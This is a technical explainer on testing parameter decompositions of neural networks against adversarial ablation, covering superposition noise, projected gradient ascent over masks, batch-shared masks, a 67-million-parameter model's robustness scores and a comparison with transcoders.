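In December 2025, researchers tested the corrected construction on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotated its own two-dimensional vector five times by a fixed, randomly chosen angle. The researchers had first tried plain rotations, but these cannot suppress noise because they pass on even the smallest input. They therefore gave each circuit an on-switch, a value of 1 or 0 that determines whether the rotation takes place. Two of each circuit's four neurons carry the switch, and at every layer these two neurons reset readings below 0.25 to 0 and readings above 0.75 to 1.

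The main network was 1,000 neurons wide and held 557 circuits, the most the numbering scheme allowed with six copies of each neuron. If the circuits had not shared neurons, only 250 would have fit. The researchers ran the network once with each circuit active on its own, and tens of thousands of times with random pairs and triples of active circuits. An error of 1 meant the network did no better than always predicting the average vector.

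| Active circuits | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | first two |
| 2 | first only |
| 3 | none |

The average circuit did better. It beat guessing for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active.

The errors agreed well with the theory while they were small. In the deeper layers, and with more circuits active, they grew faster than predicted because idle circuits were switching on by mistake. Once the error in an idle circuit's switch exceeds 0.25, the reset no longer removes it. The circuit's neurons become active and let more noise through, which switches on other circuits. The researchers called this a "seizure".

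The threshold helps explain why a second active circuit made such a difference. With six copies, one active circuit can add a false reading of at most 1/6 (0.17) to an idle circuit's switch, and the reset removes it. Two active circuits that both overlap with the same idle circuit can add 0.33, which exceeds the threshold.

One of the researchers later said the theory works when $T(d/D)^2 < 0.004$. For circuits of width $d = 4$ in a network of width $D = 1{,}000$, the number of circuits $T$ must therefore be below 250, which is the number that would fit without superposition. The main test used 557 circuits, which gives a value of 0.009. By the same rule, a network would have to be about 10,000 neurons wide to hold ten times as many circuits of width 4 as would fit without superposition.

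The experiment did not ablate any circuits, so it measured only the ordinary noise that an adversary could build on. But the seizures suggest that an adversary may not need to shift the output directly. If it can push a few idle circuits past their thresholds, the resulting cascade would shift the output. In that case the square-root rule would understate the damage.

It is unclear how crowded real networks are. Early attempts to decompose GPT-2 small rarely found more rank-one pieces than a layer has neurons, far below the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has roughly 10,000 live subcomponents, or only about 415 per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. Toy networks don't settle whether training produces circuits in superposition either. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*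 (2026) concludes that one apparent example is probably something else. The less crowded a network is, the less plausible it is that an adversarial test failed because of interference between correct components.

### A design with no noise

Circuits in superposition can run without any error, at least if exactly one is active at a time. One such design divides a layer of $D$ neurons into blocks of $d$ neurons and identifies each circuit by a pair of blocks, $i$ and $j$, which gives $(D/d)^2$ circuits. The input starts in block $i$. Extra neurons carry the label $j$ and apply a huge negative bias to every block except $j$, so that only block $j$ can be active in the next layer. The circuit's first weight matrix maps block $i$ to block $j$, its second maps $j$ back to $i$, and the signal alternates between the two blocks until the circuit has finished.

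The designer tested a single layer of a similar construction, with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in 1,280 neurons. He doubts any approach that allows noise in intermediate layers, because neural networks can amplify small errors strongly. He therefore considers a bound for infinitely wide networks to be of little use for a network of a particular size. The rotation experiment gives some support to this view. His own design, however, requires that only one circuit be active and that the input include that circuit's label. It does not extend directly to several active circuits.

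Idle circuits in this design would withstand even an unrestricted adversary, because each one either reads from an empty block or writes to a suppressed one and so contributes exactly zero whatever its mask. Superposition is therefore compatible with the any-combination condition. A correct decomposition can fail, however, in networks that tolerate small errors instead of blocking them. Trained networks probably tolerate them, since gradient descent does little to remove errors that are too small to affect the loss.

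### Interference in a trained language model

If features are in superposition in two layers, the connections between those features must overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) trained two small networks from different random seeds to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. The connections that served this purpose were clearly positive in both networks. The others, which the paper calls interference weights, varied independently between the networks, as one would expect of accidental by-products.

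In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. They rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, which each give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as the effect of an input token on the score of a possible next token. Because every pair of units has its own weight, the model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

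For example, when the model has read the word ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN", it should predict "E". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse, though other contributions usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights by effectiveness (an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises when the weight is removed). The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and the strongest were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle range, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights were helpful on average and 12.7 per cent had no effect.

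Most of the virtual weights can go at little cost. The researchers removed them in order, beginning with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

This is good evidence that a trained model contains a great many connections that hardly matter, even when removed together, but not that adversarial removal would be harmless. The order of removal was fixed in advance and the same for every input, so weakly helpful and weakly harmful weights were removed together and their effects on the loss could offset each other. An adversary could remove only the helpful ones. It could also make a different choice for each input, which matters because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

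The result does not carry over directly to parameter decomposition either. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so removing a virtual weight does not correspond to any change in the model's parameters. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, but they did not test this.

The same arithmetic may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker could slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their small effects on it add up. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally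 easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable in synthetic settings, and that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why an attack on one model often works on another. Superposition is therefore a plausible cause of adversarial examples, though not necessarily the main one in real models. If the parallel with ablation holds, it also suggests a limit on VPD's adversarial training. Training a network to resist attacks can reduce its interference, but VPD keeps the network fixed and trains only the decomposition. It can divide the weights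 differently or count more of them as important, but it can't remove the interference.

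## Building the adversary and limiting what it may exploit

An adversary for ablation tests has to find parts that cancel each other out or back each other up, but it should not succeed merely by adding up thousands of harmless errors. Bushnaq and colleagues build theirs from a standard optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts the masks to increase the damage. To keep it from exploiting noise, they apply the same removals to many texts at once.

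### What random removals miss

There are far too many permitted combinations to check them all, so SPD samples. For each component it draws $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, runs the masked network and compares the output with the original. The random reconstruction loss is the average over $S$ such draws:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\mid W),\, f(x\mid W'(r^{(s)}))\big).$$

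$D$ is the KL divergence for a language model, or the squared error for a network that outputs plain numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough for SPD, and kept that setting for VPD.

Even when the average of $D$ over all combinations is small, $D$ can be large for a few of them. If the average were exactly 0, $D$ would be 0 for every combination, because it is never negative and varies continuously with $r$. But training never gets the average to exactly 0.

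Random draws rarely hit those combinations because their averages are so similar. The average of 10,000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Random masks therefore almost always leave the unused components at about half strength overall, and practically never remove nearly all of them.

This hides real faults as well as interference noise. In the cancelling pair from earlier, A adds 3 to the output and B subtracts 3. With one such pair, random masks typically shift the output by 1.2 and the worst mask shifts it by 3, so the random test does reasonably well. With 100 pairs, the typical shift grows to 12 and the worst to 300.

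Draws can vary in how many weight matrices they mask. SPD combined a loss that masked all the matrices together with one that masked a single matrix at a time. The second loss needs a separate forward pass for every matrix, which would mean 24 passes for the 67-million-parameter model. VPD instead picks a random number from 1 to 24 at each token position and masks that many matrices, so a single pass can cover the whole range. This makes the draws more varied, but they are still not chosen to find the worst case.

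The adversarial reconstruction loss replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x\mid W),\, f(x\mid W'(r))\big).$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly either. An optimiser can only search for a combination that comes close to it.

### Searching for the worst mask

The search method is projected gradient ascent, which researchers also use to create adversarial examples. It works as follows:

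1. Start every $r$ at a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each $r$ into a mask, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, and run the network with the masked weights.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the masked network's output and the original output.
4. Compute the slope for each $r$, meaning how fast the divergence would rise if that $r$ rose slightly. Add the slope times a step size to $r$.
5. Reset any $r$ below 0 to 0 and any $r$ above 1 to 1.
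6. Go back to step 2, until the planned number of steps is complete.

Step 4 is what makes the search affordable. Removing components one at a time would take thousands of runs to find out which of them matter, but a single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes together. For a subcomponent with read direction $V_c$ and write direction $U_c$, the slope at one token is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial r_c} = (1-g_c)\,(V_c\cdot x)\,(U_c\cdot \delta),$$

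where $x$ is the activation that enters the weight matrix and $\delta$ is the slope of the divergence with respect to the matrix's output. A subcomponent gets a steep slope if it reads a lot from the activation and writes in a direction to which the final output is sensitive. If its causal importance is 1, the factor $1-g_c$ is 0 and the adversary cannot touch it. It can always attack the leftover terms, which discourages training from leaving any real computation there.

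The cancelling pair is small enough to work through by hand. Its output is $10 + 3a - 3b$, and both components supposedly have importance 0, so their masks $a$ and $b$ equal their values of $r$. Since the output is a plain number, the squared error $9(a-b)^2$ takes the place of the KL divergence. The slope is $18(a-b)$ for $a$ and the negative of that for $b$. Starting from 0.6 and 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the search goes like this:

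| Updates so far | a | b | Output | Squared error | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10.30 | 0.09 | 1.80 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 11.38 | 1.90 | 8.28 | −8.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 18 | −18 |

The second update would have taken $a$ to 1.61 and $b$ to −0.51, so step 5 resets them to 1 and 0. A third update changes nothing. The search has found one of the two worst combinations, which keeps A and removes B. If the search had started with $b$ slightly larger than $a$, it would have found the other, which gives an output of 7.

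The search would have found neither from a start with $a = b$, because both slopes are then 0. The intact network is also such a starting point in every decomposition, because its divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value. The search cannot begin from there, which is a good reason to use random starting values.

Even a random start can fail. The pair of backups from earlier has the output $10 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, which falls below 10 only when the two masks add up to less than 1. From 0.4 and 0.3, one update with the same step size takes both masks to 0 and the output to 7. From 0.7 and 0.6, small changes to the masks leave the output at 10, so both slopes are 0 and the search ends where it began without finding any damage. Half of all random starts for this pair get stuck this way. The language model uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so its slopes are rarely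 exactly 0, but they can be too small to be useful.

The damage a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Finding large damage proves that a harmful combination exists, but finding little may mean either that the decomposition is sound or that the search got stuck. Repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the worst result makes it less likely that a small value comes from a stuck search.

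The strength of the search also depends on how far it can move each $r$. As a rough rule, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the number of steps times the learning rate (the setting for step size) at about 2, so they use a learning rate of 0.1 for 20 steps and 0.01 for 200. An optimiser such as Adam rescales the slopes so that each step is usually no larger than about the learning rate. A total of 2 is then enough to take any $r$ from one end of its range to the other and back. Taking more steps at a proportionally lower rate lets the search tune the combination more finely, without letting it go any farther.

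The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a test is. In November 2025, leesharkey (2025), in *[TEST PR] Adding PGD CE Diff metric*, proposed an addition to the researchers' code with example settings of a random start and 20 steps of 0.01. The product is 0.2, a tenth of what the later rule recommends. If each step moves $r$ by about 0.01, the masks end up within 0.2 of their random starting values, so a mask that starts at 0.5 cannot reach full removal or full retention.

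### A cheaper adversary for training

Testing a finished decomposition with 20 or more adversary steps per batch is practical. Training against such an adversary takes much more compute, because each adversary step needs a forward and backward pass. VPD's main run had 400,000 training steps, so 20 adversary steps at each would have required 8 million extra passes.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid most of this computation by keeping the adversary's values of $r$ from one batch of texts to the next instead of restarting the search. The adversary makes three updates on each batch. The first two change only $r$. In the third, a single pass computes the slopes for both the adversary's update and the training update. The adversary changes $r$ to increase the divergence, while training changes the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce it. Over the whole run, the adversary makes 1.2 million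 updates, far more than it could make on any one batch.

This adversary also has about 1.3 billion values of $r$, nearly twenty times the number of parameters in the language model. It has a separate $r$ for every subcomponent and leftover term at every position in every text, and a training batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens.

With so many numbers to set, the adversary might fit the noise in every text. In their general description, Bushnaq and colleagues say they prevent this by making it use the same $r$ for all the texts in a batch, but in their training settings each text has its own values. The adversary's slowness probably restrains it during training. Each $r$ belongs to a slot in the batch, such as position 120 of text 7, and a new text fills the slot at every training step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the three updates in a step move an $r$ by at most about 0.03, so moving from 0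 to 1 takes at least 33 batches or so. By then 33 different texts have filled the slot, so only a combination that does damage on many of them can build up.

The weights of the two losses are the other settings that matter most. VPD gives the random and the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 each. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the random loss mainly keeps training from stalling early on, and it also keeps the decomposition from getting worse under ordinary masks in order to improve under the worst ones. The adversary's learning rate usually needs tuning for each new model and depends on the decomposition's learning rate. Deeper models may need more than three adversary updates per step.

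A persistent adversary can fail without anyone noticing. The decomposition changes in response to the adversary and may leave it stuck in a flat region, like the start at 0.7 and 0.6 in the backup example. The adversarial loss would then be low, and training would seem to be going well, even though harmful combinations existed elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this as a hypothetical danger and guard against it by evaluating the decomposition with fresh values of $r$ for every batch and more updates than in training. They consider this evaluation their most important measure of quality. At the end of the main run, the persistent masks caused a divergence of 0.57 nats and the fresh ones 0.93. The gap doesn't prove that the persistent adversary was stuck, because the training score comes from passes that mask only a random subset of the matrices, which probably lowers it.

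To find out what the adversary contributes, the researchers repeated the training without the adversarial loss and changed nothing else. They compared the two decompositions' prediction losses at different values of $r$. The adversarially trained one did much better, especially when $r$ was small, that is, when the test removed most of what the importances allowed. Random training has little influence on the results at small $r$ because it almost always leaves the unused components at about half strength overall. The researchers also report that if a decomposition was trained without an adversary, an adversary can find masks that make its reconstruction worse than random.

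This control is the most direct evidence that adversarial training matters. But it compares only one training run of each kind, and performance at small $r$ is close to performance under joint ablation, a test that a worthless lookup table can pass. The adversary's success against randomly trained decompositions is stronger evidence of a real defect, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe it only in words, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

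### One mask for many texts

Bushnaq and colleagues justify their limit on the adversary with an example of how someone might use a decomposition. Suppose an engineer wants to erase some biology knowledge from a language model. She finds subcomponents that are important on biology texts and unused elsewhere, and removes them. The edited model should behave as before on recipes, legal contracts and computer code.

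The edit could go wrong in two ways. The set of removed subcomponents might match the pattern of noise on one recipe, so that all the tiny errors on that recipe add up. This is very unlikely, since the engineer chose the set for its connection with biology, and if it did happen, the edit would damage the model's output on that recipe and hardly anywhere else. Alternatively, some of the biology subcomponents might cancel parts of other subcomponents on ordinary text. Removing them would then damage the model's output on a great many texts, and the engineer could easily run into the problem by accident.

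The engineer chooses one set of removals and applies it to every text, so Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary do the same. In evaluation, each subcomponent has a single $r$ for the whole batch. Its mask can still differ between texts, because $r$ only has an effect where the subcomponent is judged at least partly unimportant.

To share $r$ across texts, the search averages the slopes over all the texts before moving $r$. If A and B cancel on every text, the slope on each text moves their values in $r$ apart, and the average slope is as steep as the slope on a single text. This holds even if A raises the output on some texts and lowers it on others, as long as B always does the opposite. If the contributions are only noise, removing a component increases the divergence on about half the texts and decreases it on the rest, so the slopes mostly average out.

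Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers make a similar distinction. An ordinary attack computes a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is one pattern that has to fool the classifier on many different images, so it cannot rely on the details of any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call their approach "somewhat related" to this work. But an image perturbation has to be small and changes the input rather than the weights, whereas a shared mask may completely remove thousands of the network's subcomponents.

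Sharing also makes the test less sensitive to rare faults. VPD's main robustness scores come from batches of 128 texts. If a combination causes a divergence of 4 nats on one text and none on the others, it raises the average by only 0.03 nats. Finding it barely improves the adversary's objective, and researchers are unlikely to notice it in the score. That is reasonable if the decomposition is meant for general use. Someone who cares about a narrow subject, such as drug doses, would do better to fill a whole batch with texts on that subject.

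### How much sharing reduces the effect of noise

A simplified calculation shows how many inputs have to share a mask before noise stops being a problem. It assumes a linear readout, which means that the output is simply the sum of the components' contributions. Suppose $N$ unused components each contribute $+e$ or $-e$ to the output on each of $B$ inputs, with all the signs independent and random. Write the contributions as a matrix $A$ with a row for each input and a column for each component. The adversary removes a fraction $s_c$ of component $c$, and the fraction is the same on every input. The shifts in the output are then the entries of $-As$, and their root-mean-square size is

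$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert As\rVert}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

No entry of $s$ exceeds 1, so the length of $s$ is at most $\sqrt{N}$. A matrix can lengthen a vector by no more than a factor called its largest singular value. For a large matrix of random signs this is about $e(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{B})$. Multiplying the two limits and dividing by $\sqrt{B}$ gives

$$\text{shift} \;\lesssim\; e\sqrt{N}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{N}{B}}\right).$$

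With the 10,000 components and contributions of 0.001 from the earlier noise example, the limits are:

| Inputs that share the mask | Largest typical shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 |

The limit for a single input is about twice the shift of 5 that an adversary can actually achieve, because the calculation lets $s$ match every sign in the row. That would require adding extra copies of some components, and a mask can only remove them. Removing all 10,000 components together typically shifts the output by 0.1, so an adversary that must use the same mask on a million inputs can do hardly more damage through noise than joint ablation does. With 10,000 inputs, it can do at most twice as much. If the output is again the log-odds of one word against another, a shift of 0.2 causes a divergence of about 0.004 nats, compared with 2.4 for the unrestricted attack.

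Faults that occur on every input do not shrink in this way. Suppose two further components contribute +0.5 and −0.5 on every input. Removing just one of them shifts the output by 0.5, however many inputs share the mask. When the adversary chooses a mask for a single input, this shift is a tenth of what it can produce by exploiting noise, so the score would give almost no information about the fault. When a million inputs share the mask, the shift is more than four times the most that noise can produce.

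Applying the formula to VPD's evaluation requires knowing what counts as an input. A batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each has 65,536 token positions. If each subcomponent has one $r$ for the whole batch, all 65,536 positions share it. If it has a separate $r$ for each position in the text, only 128 tokens share each one. Evaluation probably uses one $r$ for the whole batch, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't say so outright. They write that $r$ is shared "across the batch", and the setting is named "shared_across_batch" in their code, which could mean either. But in their notation, the training values are labelled by text, token position, matrix and component, while the evaluation values are labelled only by matrix and component.

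The number of inputs that share each value affects how to interpret the scores. With the numbers from the example, the limit on the shift from noise is 0.14 if 65,536 inputs share each value and 0.98 if 128 do. The adversary chooses about 39,000 numbers for the whole batch in the first case, fewer than there are token positions, and about 20 million in the second. A poor score would be much better evidence of systematic faults in the first case.

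Real noise is probably easier to exploit than the formula suggests. First, tokens in the same text share a subject and a style, and interference from the same active features tends to have the same sign on all of them, so the 65,536 positions amount to fewer independent inputs. Second, a real network isn't a linear readout. If a shift in an early layer switches on idle circuits, as in the hand-built rotation network, the damage can grow out of proportion to the shift. The formula is therefore a guide to how batch size matters, but it doesn't give a threshold for separating noise from faults in a trained model.

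### Attacking a single prompt

Sharing does not help when there is only one text. Researchers sometimes want to know which subcomponents produce one particular prediction, such as the next word after a given sentence. They then adjust the causal importances on that prompt alone and test the result with the usual ablations. An adversary allowed to ablate any part of the model could tune its ablations to the noise on that prompt, as in the top row of the table.

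Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary choose masks only for subcomponents that are live on the prompt, meaning that the original importance predictor gave them a value above 0 there. All other subcomponents get random masks. If each of the 205 subcomponents that are live at an average token contributed noise of 0.001, removing the harmful half would shift the output by only 0.1, compared with 5 if the adversary could choose among 10,000 subcomponents. The live subcomponents also include the ones most likely to matter, since the new explanation typically keeps some of them and discards the rest, and the adversary tests whether the discarded ones were dispensable.

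But this limit relies on the predictor being right. If it gave importance 0 to a subcomponent that the model does use on this prompt, the adversary is not allowed to attack that subcomponent, and random masks will usually leave it partly in place, so the error could go undetected. A shared mask doesn't exclude such a subcomponent, because it covers every subcomponent wherever its importance is below 1. The restricted test on a single prompt is therefore only as trustworthy as the decomposition behind it, which needs a separate test on many texts.

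### Aiming the search

Bushnaq and colleagues call their present search "relatively primitive" and expect a better one to produce more robust decompositions. They mainly suggest concentrating the search on combinations of subcomponents that are likely to matter. For a given text, the adversary would focus on subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch, and it would add or remove all the subcomponents important on one of those texts together.

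This would test whether explanations of different inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on a recipe and another explains it on a contract, adding the contract's set should not change the model's output on the recipe. The lookup table from earlier fails this test because adding the component for one input spoils the output on another. An adversary with one control per input would find this failure on its first try, without searching through the masks of individual components.

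Making the adversary move whole sets also limits how much it can exploit noise. If 8,200 unused components each contribute 0.001 with a random sign, an adversary that can choose among them freely can shift the output by about 4.1. If it has to move them in 40 fixed sets of 205, most of the noise cancels within each set, and the largest shift is about 0.23. This protection would work on a single text, unlike a mask shared across a large batch, as long as the sets came from other texts.

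A search restricted to these lines would miss some faults. Two components that cancel each other might belong to the same set, and the adversary would then always move them together. The leftover terms are never important on any text, so no set would include them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose that the sampler focus on these lines while still covering the full range of masks.

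## Measuring the robustness of a whole decomposition

The most detailed robustness scores for a whole language model come from a 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained and decomposed. The scores range from nearly perfect to total failure, depending on the ablation used.

### The model and its parts

The model is a small, standard transformer with four layers. It takes up to 512 tokens as input and predicts the next one from a vocabulary of 50,277. It was trained on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all its weights except the table that converts tokens into activations. These 28 million weights form 24 matrices. Each layer has four for attention and two for the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention.

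The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, most of which were not live after training. A subcomponent counts as live here if its average causal importance is above one millionth.

| Layer | Available | Live | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

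The 205 used subcomponents average about 8.5 per matrix. Writing down their read and write directions takes 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, which is 1 to 3 per cent of the number of weights. If the decomposition is right, this small share of the network is enough to explain a typical prediction.

### What survives ordinary ablation

The simplest check is to remove the unused parts and measure the model's loss on text it was not trained on. This validation loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Every row below except the first also leaves out the leftover terms.

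| Subcomponents kept | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the subcomponents with importance 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, although it would not change if they did nothing. Also removing everything with importance up to 0.5 adds only another 0.08, so most of the increase comes from parts that the decomposition labels as completely unused.

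The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 seems modest when expressed as a probability, but much larger when expressed as lost training. The typical probability of the correct token falls from 1 in 15 to 1 in 19. The last column, "Pretraining compute recovered", gives the share of the original training run after which the original model had the same loss. The model had already reached 2.94 after about 11,800 of the run's 100,000 steps, so by this measure, keeping only the important parts loses almost nine tenths of the training.

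Both descriptions are correct, because a language model learns most of what it knows early in training and then improves very slowly. This makes the compute measure useful, since a small rise in loss can hide the disappearance of abilities that took a long time to learn. But the measure somewhat overstates the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.94, because the learning rate was still high early in the run. A model trained for only 11,800 steps, with the rate lowered on schedule, would probably have reached a lower loss.

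The only other figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found to compare these percentages with is 10 per cent, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. Their own figures of 8 to 27 per cent are for a whole model, but a very small one, and they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

### Attacks of 20 to 320 steps

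For the adversarial test, the researchers searched for the most damaging shared mask on a batch of 128 texts, then repeated the search with more steps each time.

| Adversary steps | KL divergence (nats) | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | |
| 40 | 1.35 | 1.6 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2.8 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 6.6 times |
| 320 | 40.2 | 1.6 times |

These numbers need a scale. A natural reference point is a model that knows nothing and gives each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability. Its divergence from the original model is

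$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln 50{,}277 - H(P) \approx 10.8 - 2.7 = 8.1 \text{ nats},$$

where $H(P)$ is the average uncertainty (entropy) of the original model's predictions. This is close to the model's loss of 2.71 if its confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

The ablated model is still clearly better than a uniform guess at 80 steps, but far worse than one at 160. An ablation that only erased what the model had learned would leave the divergence near 8, so a value of 25 means that the ablated model gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The tokens that the original model rates as likely get a typical probability of about $10^{-12}$, compared with $2\times10^{-5}$ from a uniform guess.

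Bushnaq and colleagues use a different reference point, the divergence of about 67 that results from setting all 24 matrices to zero. I think this comparison is misleading because it makes a divergence of 25 look like partial damage.

The zeroed network probably scores so badly because the model uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them. With every matrix zeroed, the activation for a token passes straight through to the output, where it matches that same token best, so the network confidently predicts that the token will repeat. Above about 8 nats, a higher divergence mainly reflects greater confidence in wrong predictions.

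An average can also hide how the damage is distributed. If 40% of token positions had a divergence of 60 nats and the rest had none, the average would be 24. The median, or the share of positions above 8 nats, would show whether the attack breaks the model everywhere or only at some positions.

After 20 steps the damage is much milder. The researchers had the ablated model write text and found it "not *entirely* nonsensical". The 0.93 score mentioned earlier came from a similar test, so small differences between such scores probably mean little.

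### Why the score collapses

The jump between 80 and 160 steps may simply reflect a change in how far the attacker can move, though it could have other causes. The table's notes, in the paper and online, don't give a learning rate, so it is unclear whether Bushnaq and colleagues followed their own rule of keeping the product of steps and learning rate at about 2.

The answer would change how to read the table. If the product of the rate and the number of steps was 2 in every row, then even the 20-step attack could move any $r$ across its whole range. The low score at 20 steps would indicate real robustness against a crude search, and the later rows would show what finer tuning adds. If the rate was instead fixed at 0.01, as in the example settings once proposed for the code, the five attacks could move each $r$ by at most about 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. They could first cross the full range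 of 1 somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, which is where the model collapses. The low scores would then show only that masks fairly close to random ones do limited damage, which the random test had already shown.

Exploited noise is another candidate. If all 65,536 token positions share one mask, the formula from the previous section implies that the adversary can use noise to produce a shift up to about 1.4 times that of joint ablation. Divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so the divergence would roughly double. Joint ablation raised the loss by 0.23, which suggests that exploited noise could raise it by at most about half a nat.

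That limit is too precise for two reasons. First, loss and divergence measure different things. Random masks raised the loss by 0.13, but a similar test gave a divergence of 0.24. Divergence includes every change from the original predictions, even changes that better fit the actual text, while loss measures only the net harm. A limit of about 1 nat is therefore just as plausible, and the 20-step score falls within it. Second, and more seriously, the batch would contain only 128 independent inputs if the noise were the same throughout each text. The possible shift would then be almost 10 times that of joint ablation, and the same rule would give more than 20 nats, although it is no longer reliable for shifts that large. Noise could thus explain almost the whole table or only its top rows, depending on how much the tokens in a text have in common.

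Finally, the decomposition may contain real faults that take a long search to find. Training may not have removed them, because its adversary never ran for 160 steps on the same texts.

Applying the mask from the 160-step attack to new texts would do much to separate noise from faults. The search produces values for $r$, which anyone can combine with the importances that the predictor assigns to other texts, using only one forward pass per batch. If the divergence fell back to about the level of joint ablation, the attack had fitted its mask to the original 128 texts. If it stayed near 25, the mask would break the model on text in general, as a systematic fault would.

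A mask that transfers could still work by adding up thousands of small effects that are similar on most texts. One could test this by restoring the removed subcomponents in groups. If restoring a few dozen repaired the model, they would be good candidates for parts that cancel or back each other up. A gradual recovery as thousands were restored would suggest accumulated interference. Repeating the search on larger batches would also help, because they leave less room for exploiting noise. All of these experiments should keep the product of steps and learning rate constant, because differences in how far the attack can move the mask would again confound the result.

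### A comparison with transcoders

A gentler test of robustness changes a part's surroundings without searching for the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues used this approach to compare VPD with transcoders, which are substitute layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in loss. With equal numbers of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, and this held for three ways of counting the parts.

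But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while each transcoder had been trained only to imitate its own layer. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, using three protocols. In the first, each transcoder receives activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the second, each receives the activations of the intact model. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time. A transcoder that exactly reproduced its layer would do equally well under all three. The table gives results for transcoders that each replace a single layer.

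| Method | Trained with | Tested with | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | modified activations | modified activations | 0.32 at best |
| Transcoders | modified activations | intact activations | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders | intact activations | intact activations | 0.18 at best |
| Transcoders | intact activations | modified activations | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders | one layer replaced | one layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
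| Transcoders | one layer replaced | all four replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | its usual masks | any of the three | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders perform 3 to 20 times worse when training and testing conditions don't match. Those trained on modified activations do badly on intact ones, even though intact activations contain no errors. They evidently learned to correct the mistakes of the earlier substitutes as well as to imitate their own layer. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, have the same weakness.

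The transcoders often outperform VPD when they are tested under the same conditions they were trained in. With 16 active latents per layer and intact activations, their loss rises by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues consider VPD's higher loss an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a model that can compensate for one particular pattern of errors will outperform one that cannot.

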